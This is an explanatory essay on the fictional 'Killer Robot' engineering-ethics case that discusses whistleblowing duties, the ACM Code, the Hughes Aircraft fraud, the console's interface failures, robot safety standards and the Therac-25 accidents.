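According to the teaching page *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, disclosure is permissible if the first three conditions are met and obligatory if all five are. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes a stricter version that requires the employee to go as far as the board of directors and have "strong evidence" that disclosure will work.

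Anderson could not have met these conditions in December 1990 because no robot existed yet. She had a well-founded prediction of danger but no proof.

Before delivery, Yardley could have shown Cybernetics proof that the software that would move the arm had failed a test, and Cybernetics would probably have kept the robot switched off. She had not tried the internal channels, but she could have gone to Reynolds and then to Waterson within a day. If they had done nothing, TU Delft's version would have obliged her to warn Cybernetics. The stricter version might have left her waiting for a board meeting while the robots shipped, which is a good reason to prefer TU Delft's.

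Worthington's case fits De George's conditions poorly. By the time he spoke, Matthews was dead and everyone knew the software was dangerous. The conditions concern preventing harm, but Worthington mainly helped establish who was responsible for harm that had already occurred.

People disagree about whether anyone can have a duty to take such risks. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that employers often demote, bully or fire whistleblowers, which is a reason to hesitate before calling disclosure obligatory. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* says the demand seems unfair because the engineer did not intentionally cause the danger and should not have to sacrifice so much to remove it. It still holds that a grave enough threat can require an engineer to risk a job. Yardley can rely on this objection less than most engineers can, because her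 forgery helped to hide the danger, and once she had sent the document she had a particular duty to correct it.

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* objects that De George overlooks the courage needed to follow his conditions. This objection suggests that knowing the conditions would not have been enough for Yardley, though it does not show that they are wrong.

### The ACM Code

After Worthington's disclosures, the fictional president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a real professional society, announces an investigation of members who worked on the robot. She quotes the society's actual code of ethics, from a draft published in May 1992. Under the code, members must avoid harm, be honest, credit intellectual property, respect privacy and honour confidentiality. They must also evaluate computer systems thoroughly, with special attention to risks.

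Yardley's fake test and Samuels's copied routines clearly violate the Code. The Code is less helpful in Worthington's case, because honesty and avoiding harm favoured disclosure, privacy and confidentiality counted against it, and the passages Epstein quotes do not rank these duties. The society can discipline only its own members, and in this case it acts only after a death.

Reading such a code may not change what developers do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM Code, as revised in 2018, and saw a summary of the code. The others read only that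 the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma where 60 per cent of professionals would choose a given option anyway, the Code would have had to shift that figure by roughly 27 percentage points for the effect to be reliably detectable with groups of this size. The comparison group had also read about ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the Code adds to a general reminder. The participants only said what they would do, and no manager like Johnson was threatening their jobs.

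One result is more encouraging for teachers who use stories. A dilemma about software that cheats tests resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars reduced their emissions only when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 students would have, as would 42 of the 105 professionals. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that knowing the story changed their answers.

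### Hughes Aircraft

A real case much closer to Yardley's began in the mid-1980s at a Hughes Aircraft division in Newport Beach, California. The division made hybrids, sealed microcircuits for missiles, aircraft and other military equipment. Government contracts required it to test each one and record the results. *The Hughes Whistleblowing Case*, a history for students, reports that about 10 per cent of the parts failed at least one test, and that pressure to deliver urgent orders led some staff to skip tests. The Ninth Circuit's 1994 appeal ruling, *U.S. v. Hughes Aircraft Co., Inc*, describes how a supervisor, Donald LaRue, arranged for the paperwork to show falsely that every part had passed every test.

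Margaret Goodearl, who ran the test area with LaRue, and Ruth Ibarra, a quality inspector, tried to stop this from inside the company. Managers repeatedly threatened to fire Goodearl. When she filed a harassment complaint, one of them tore it up in front of her. She and Ibarra then called a government fraud hotline and began collecting evidence. LaRue had put two leaking missile parts on his desk, intending to pass them. The women photocopied the records of the failed tests and put everything back. Hughes shipped the parts, the Defense Department intercepted them, and new tests confirmed the leaks.

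In June 1992, a jury convicted Hughes of conspiring to defraud the government, and the judge fined it $3.5 million. In 1996 the company paid another $4.05 million to settle a civil suit the women had started. The Department of Justice's *Hughes Aircraft Pays $4.05 Million to Settle Fraud Case* (1996) says the missing tests affected about 75 government programmes. The women shared $891,000, but they had suffered for speaking up. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Hughes Whistle-Blowers to Split $891,000* (1996) reports that Goodearl had gone bankrupt and was working as a housekeeper, while Ibarra, by then Ruth Aldred, had needed welfare before finding work.

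Goodearl came much closer than Yardley to meeting De George's conditions. She had complained internally many times, and she and Ibarra had copies of the evidence. But the danger was less certain than at Silicon Techtronics. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury Convicts Hughes of Plot to Defraud U.S* (1992) notes that the indictment did not allege that any part had caused a weapon to fail, and that most of the tests concerned long-term durability. The women also had months to gather proof, whereas Yardley had only days before delivery. Yardley might have acted differently if she had known of an outside body to call, though Goodearl's experience would have given her little reassurance about the consequences.

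### Individual and corporate responsibility

Hughes blamed the affair on a single "line supervisor", but the jury acquitted LaRue and convicted the company. Jurors' comments suggested they thought he had acted under pressure. Hughes argued on appeal that it could not be guilty if LaRue was innocent. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the jury could have based its verdict on what other supervisors and employees had done or failed to do.

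In the fictional case, public opinion also turns against the company. Yoder reports that 79 per cent of people want Samuels acquitted and that a television presenter has called him "a product of his environment". Yoder thinks this excuses too much. He recalls a rabbi teaching him that, under the Talmud, a town's leaders must do penance for a murder committed there, in addition to any punishment the murderer receives. By this reasoning, Waterson and Johnson owed an admission of responsibility from the start, whatever the courts decided about Samuels.

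Yoder calls the relationship between a company and its employees a feedback loop. Management created the conditions for the accident, and employees who behaved badly made those conditions worse. Yardley, for example, committed her forgery because Johnson threatened the division. The forgery allowed him to deliver on time, which gave Waterson good reason to think that threats worked.

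## The operator console and the missing physical safeguards

Johnson was willing to ship faulty arm software because he believed the operator could always stop the robot. In *The Killer Robot Interface*, the journal paper in Epstein's case, interface professor Horace Gritty explains why the operator, Matthews, could not stop it. He bases his account on police photographs, the system log and the company's simulator.

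### The last two and a half minutes

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:22:30 | "ROBOT DYNAMICS INTEGRITY ERROR - 45" appears on the screen, in green and without a sound |
| 10:24:00 | The arm's motion becomes violent enough to notice |
| 10:24:05 | Matthews sees the message, does not understand it, and tries the "emergency abort" submenu |
| 10:24:45 | The arm turns from an acid bath and sweeps towards the console; at about this time Matthews opens the manual |
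| 10:25:00 | The arm enters the operator's area; Matthews tries the abort again, and the arm strikes him |

The message had been on the screen for 95 seconds when Matthews noticed it, and he had about 55 seconds left. The arm did not look dangerous at first, which fits an oscillation that starts small and keeps growing.

Shutting down the robot took six menu choices, which Matthews tried to make with the keypad on the right of the keyboard. Num Lock was on, so the keys typed digits instead of moving the cursor, and the menus did not respond. Bloody fingerprints show that he was still using the keypad when he died.

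Gritty boasts of his "uncanny accuracy", but some of these times must be guesses, because the log could record when the message appeared but not when Matthews saw it. He may have glanced at the message earlier and taken it for good news, since green meant that everything was normal everywhere else on the console.

The console was an IBM PS/2, which IBM normally sold with a keyboard that also had separate arrow keys, unaffected by Num Lock. Epstein does not mention separate arrow keys. If Matthews had them, they were working and a few centimetres from his hand, but he could easily have overlooked them while facing a runaway robot.

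### How long a working abort would have taken

Epstein never says how long the six choices take when the keys work. The keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980, provides a rough estimate. It adds up standard times for the steps of a routine task, including 0.28 seconds for an average typist to press a key and 1.35 seconds for a mental step such as deciding what to choose.

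The main menu had 20 items, and so did some of the submenus. If every menu had 20, the right item would be about ten presses away on average, and Matthews would then have to press Enter:

6 × (1.35 + 11 × 0.28) ≈ 27 seconds

This estimate is not Epstein's, and it depends on the size of the menus. With two menus of 20 items and four menus of five items, the same method gives about 18 seconds.

If he had taken 27 seconds, Matthews would have finished at about 10:24:32, before the arm turned towards him. But when Gritty commanded the simulated robot to move a part, it took 20 seconds to respond. With the same lag, the real arm would have stopped at about 10:24:52, eight seconds before it reached the operator's area.

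The model also assumes a practised user who makes no mistakes. If fear and inexperience had doubled Matthews's time, he would have finished at 10:24:58, and a lag of a few seconds could have killed him. Num Lock may well have led to his death, but he would have been in serious danger even with it off.

Gritty's remedies include a mouse, which he says would be almost instantaneous, and letting operators choose an item by typing its first letter. In the model, pointing with a mouse takes 1.1 seconds, clicking takes 0.2, and moving a hand from one device to another takes 0.4. For comparison, the last row below shows a dedicated stop button, which Gritty never suggests.

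| Method of stopping the robot | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor keys and Enter | 6 × (1.35 + 11 × 0.28) | 27 |
| Mouse | 0.4 + 6 × (1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2) | 16 |
| First letters | 6 × (1.35 + 0.28) | 10 |
| One stop button | 1.35 + 0.4 + 0.28 | 2 |

Selecting menu items by first letter was faster than using the mouse and would have worked with Num Lock on, although several items in a 20-item menu would probably share a letter. But most of the delay came from having to make six choices. The deepest route through the console's menus went through the main menu, a submenu and four pop-up menus, which is also six choices. If Gritty counted this way, no task on the console took more menu choices than stopping the robot in an emergency.

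### The console's design

Gritty judges the console by eight "golden rules" from a real textbook by Ben Shneiderman. An interface should be consistent, offer shortcuts to frequent users, give informative feedback, show when a task is complete, handle errors simply, make actions easy to reverse, keep users in control and demand little of their short-term memory. Gritty finds violations of all eight rules, but four problems contributed most to Matthews's death.

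The console's worst flaw was its inconsistent alarms. Other error messages came in almost any colour with almost any musical effect, but the danger warning was green and silent, which made it less noticeable than routine errors. Consistency alone would not have fixed this, because an operator who hears the same tune after every typing mistake learns to ignore it. A danger warning has to look and sound different from routine error messages.

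Missing feedback made the keypad problem harder to diagnose. The console sometimes reported in detail what the robot was doing and sometimes showed nothing, so an operator could not tell whether a command had failed or was still in progress. In the up to 40 seconds between his first attempt and opening the manual, Matthews evidently never worked out that he was typing digits. He would have known if the console had displayed "Num Lock is on". Better still, the program could have ignored Num Lock whenever a menu was open, since digits had no use there.

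Recovering from errors was also difficult. The Escape key normally took the operator back up through the menus, but most actions were in practice irreversible once the robot was in an exceptional condition, which was when the operator was most likely to make a mistake.

Finally, the console relied on the operator's memory. A yellow message at the bottom of the screen told Matthews to enter the "DYNAMICAL ERROR ROBOT ABORT COMMAND SEQUENCE" promptly, but did not give the sequence, though the programmers could have included it. He had to remember it or find it in a four-volume manual on a desk well away from the screen. The police found one volume open at the index entry for errors.

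### Eight hours of training

Good training might have made up for some of this. In the requirements document quoted in *The Case of the Killer Robot*, Silicon Techtronics promised 40 hours of training, with "exhaustive coverage" of the safety procedures for dangerous conditions. The company also had to test the operators, and only those who passed could use the robot in a factory.

Several operators at Cybernetics said in sworn statements that they received one working day of training, almost none of it on dangerous conditions. They considered the written test a joke. One said that nobody had ever told her or Matthews that the arm could swing violently. Samuels's supporters, who collected these statements, had an interest in blaming the company, but the open manual suggests that Matthews did not know what to do.

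The condition that killed the operator was number 26 in its section of the requirements document. If that section had only 26 entries, spending the whole day of training on them would have allowed about 18 minutes each. Forty hours would have allowed about an hour and a half each, though the course also had to cover normal operation.

More hours of training might still not have been enough. Gritty took the company's course and often had to look up menu choices in the manuals, even though he was an expert and no robot was moving towards him. Operators would also have needed to practise on the simulator, and to repeat the practice, because people forget procedures they rarely use.

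Cybernetics deserves some blame, though nobody in the story assigns it any. Its contract was for 40 hours of training, and it could see that its staff had received eight. It could have kept them away from the robot until Silicon Techtronics supplied the rest.

### Gritty against Silber

Gritty calls the interface designer, rather than Samuels, "the more guilty party". Silber, who investigated the faked tests, agrees with some of Gritty's criticisms but will not put all the blame on the interface. He wonders whether the company knew about the fault and relied on the operator to deal with it.

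Johnson's words support Silber. He called the user interface "our fall back" in an e-mail to Reynolds and "our line of defense" when he asked Yardley to fake the tests. Yoder, the ethicist, asks why the company avoided testing the interface more rigorously if it mattered so much.

Gritty also has trouble identifying a defendant, because Epstein's cast of characters includes no interface designer. Reynolds had dismissed interfaces as a side issue and turned down Anderson's prototype, so perhaps nobody with the right skills was assigned to design the interface. If so, the managers who left that work undone are at fault.

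Gritty is right that a better console could have saved Matthews despite the bad code, though correcting the code alone could also have saved him. The two professors disagree about blame, but their accounts of the cause are compatible.

Johnson's reasoning was defensible in principle. Engineers often use several layers of protection so that one can fail without hurting anyone. If each of the ten robots shipped had one dangerous episode a year and operators stopped 99 in 100 of them, the robots would injure someone about once in ten years. If operators stopped only half, there would be five injuries a year. Johnson did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

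The layers of defence also depended on each other. The operator had to stop the robot through the same software that had gone wrong, while the robot's violent motion made it harder for him to think clearly. A reliable last defence would have to work even when both the software and the operator failed.

### Stop buttons, fences and automatic shutdown

The characters discuss the console's menus at length but barely mention physical protection. *The Case of the Killer Robot* mentions no emergency stop (a dedicated control that halts dangerous motion immediately), no guard around the robot and no automatic shutdown. Epstein does not say outright that the CX30 lacked them. But with a stop button within reach, Matthews would surely have pressed it before returning to the menus, and a proper fence would have kept the arm away from him.

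These were not new ideas in 1992. OSHA's *Guidelines For Robotics Safety* (1987), from the American workplace safety regulator, had been available for more than four years when the CX30 shipped. It lists the following among its safety measures:

- Emergency stops, such as palm buttons or pull cords, are within easy reach wherever workers need them and override all other controls.
- The robot stops automatically if a part moves at an abnormal speed or beyond its permitted area.
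- The main control panel is outside the robot's reach but within sight of it.
- Fences keep people away from the robot, and opening a gate in an interlocked fence stops all automatic operation.

The CX30's control panel was badly placed, because the arm could reach it and, according to Gritty, something sometimes blocked the operator's view of the robot. Matthews also had no escape route, since nobody had considered that an operator might need to run from the robot. He had to use the console constantly, but Silicon Techtronics could still have put it on the other side of a fence from the arm.

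OSHA also accepted lights and sounds only as supplements to physical protection, not as safeguards themselves. A loud red alarm would have given Matthews more time, but by this standard he would still have been unprotected.

An automatic stop when the error message appeared at 10:22:30 would have come 90 seconds before the arm looked violent. Stopping was justified even at the risk of false alarms halting production, because the requirements document already listed this condition among those that could cause injury. An automatic stop controlled by the same software might fail along with it, so a robot also needs a fence and a separately wired stop button, which work without the program.

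Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. Cutting the power can make an arm drop or fling what it is holding, a particular concern beside an acid bath, so OSHA recommended active brakes. In one real accident on OSHA's list, a robot's emergency stop delayed the release of compressed air, and when the operator restarted the robot, the arm jumped and jammed his thumb. In another, a welding robot malfunctioned and flung a worker against another machine, much as the early newspaper reports described Matthews's death.

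The guidelines were advice, so a company could ignore them without necessarily breaking the law. They were addressed to employers as well as inspectors. Cybernetics could itself have fenced off the robot, whatever it believed about the software.

Later guidance relies even less on the operator. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its current technical manual, says an operator should never be exposed to hazards while a robot runs automatically. An exception is a robot designed to work safely alongside people, for example by limiting its force. Employers should turn to procedures and training only after trying to design out the hazard and install safeguards. Johnson's plan relied on procedures and training from the start, but his company provided little of either.

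The current international standard, ISO 10218:2025 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and covers emergency stops, automatic protective stops and speed-limit monitoring. It also has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, the kind of figure Johnson said there was no time to establish. Part 2 covers complete installations, including perimeter protection and preventing people from becoming trapped near a robot.

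Part 1 takes some of its emergency-stop rules from a separate standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). That standard requires a stop that a single human action can trigger, that is always available and that overrides other functions. An abort that takes six menu choices and depends on Num Lock meets none of these requirements. Mehta (2025) reports that the US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary but falls under employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

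### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), shows what can happen when a real manufacturer replaces physical safeguards with software. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. Epstein's text never mentions the machine, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

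The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if the target was not in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, independent devices that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the checks.

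In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and corrected it. She did this within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets, and part of the software did not register the change. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the message, and the screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. Leveson and Turner report that the patient, who died five months later, probably received around a hundred times the prescribed dose.

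Like Matthews, the Therac-25 operator faced a numbered error with no practical way to interpret it, on a console that often displayed less serious errors. Operators of that machine saw so many malfunctions that pressing P to proceed had become routine.

Unlike Robbie, the Therac-25 did stop by itself, but the operator could restart it by pressing a single key. An automatic stop gives limited protection if the operator can cancel it without finding out what went wrong. The 1987 OSHA guidelines dealt with a similar problem at robot fences. After someone opened a gate, restarting the robot meant closing the gate and operating a switch outside the fence.

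The best evidence for hardware safeguards came after the Texas accidents, when a physicist in Chicago found the same software fault in the Therac-20. On that machine, the error blew fuses and nobody was hurt, because the hardware prevented the beam from firing. The two machines differed in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled, but the same fault is rarely seen both with and without a physical safeguard. AECL eventually added independent hardware to shut off the Therac-25's beam and replaced the cryptic messages with meaningful ones.

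AECL was slow to believe the hospitals that reported injuries, but it had not known about the fault when it sold the machines. Johnson knew the robot was faulty, which gave him a stronger reason to insist on a stop button and a fence.
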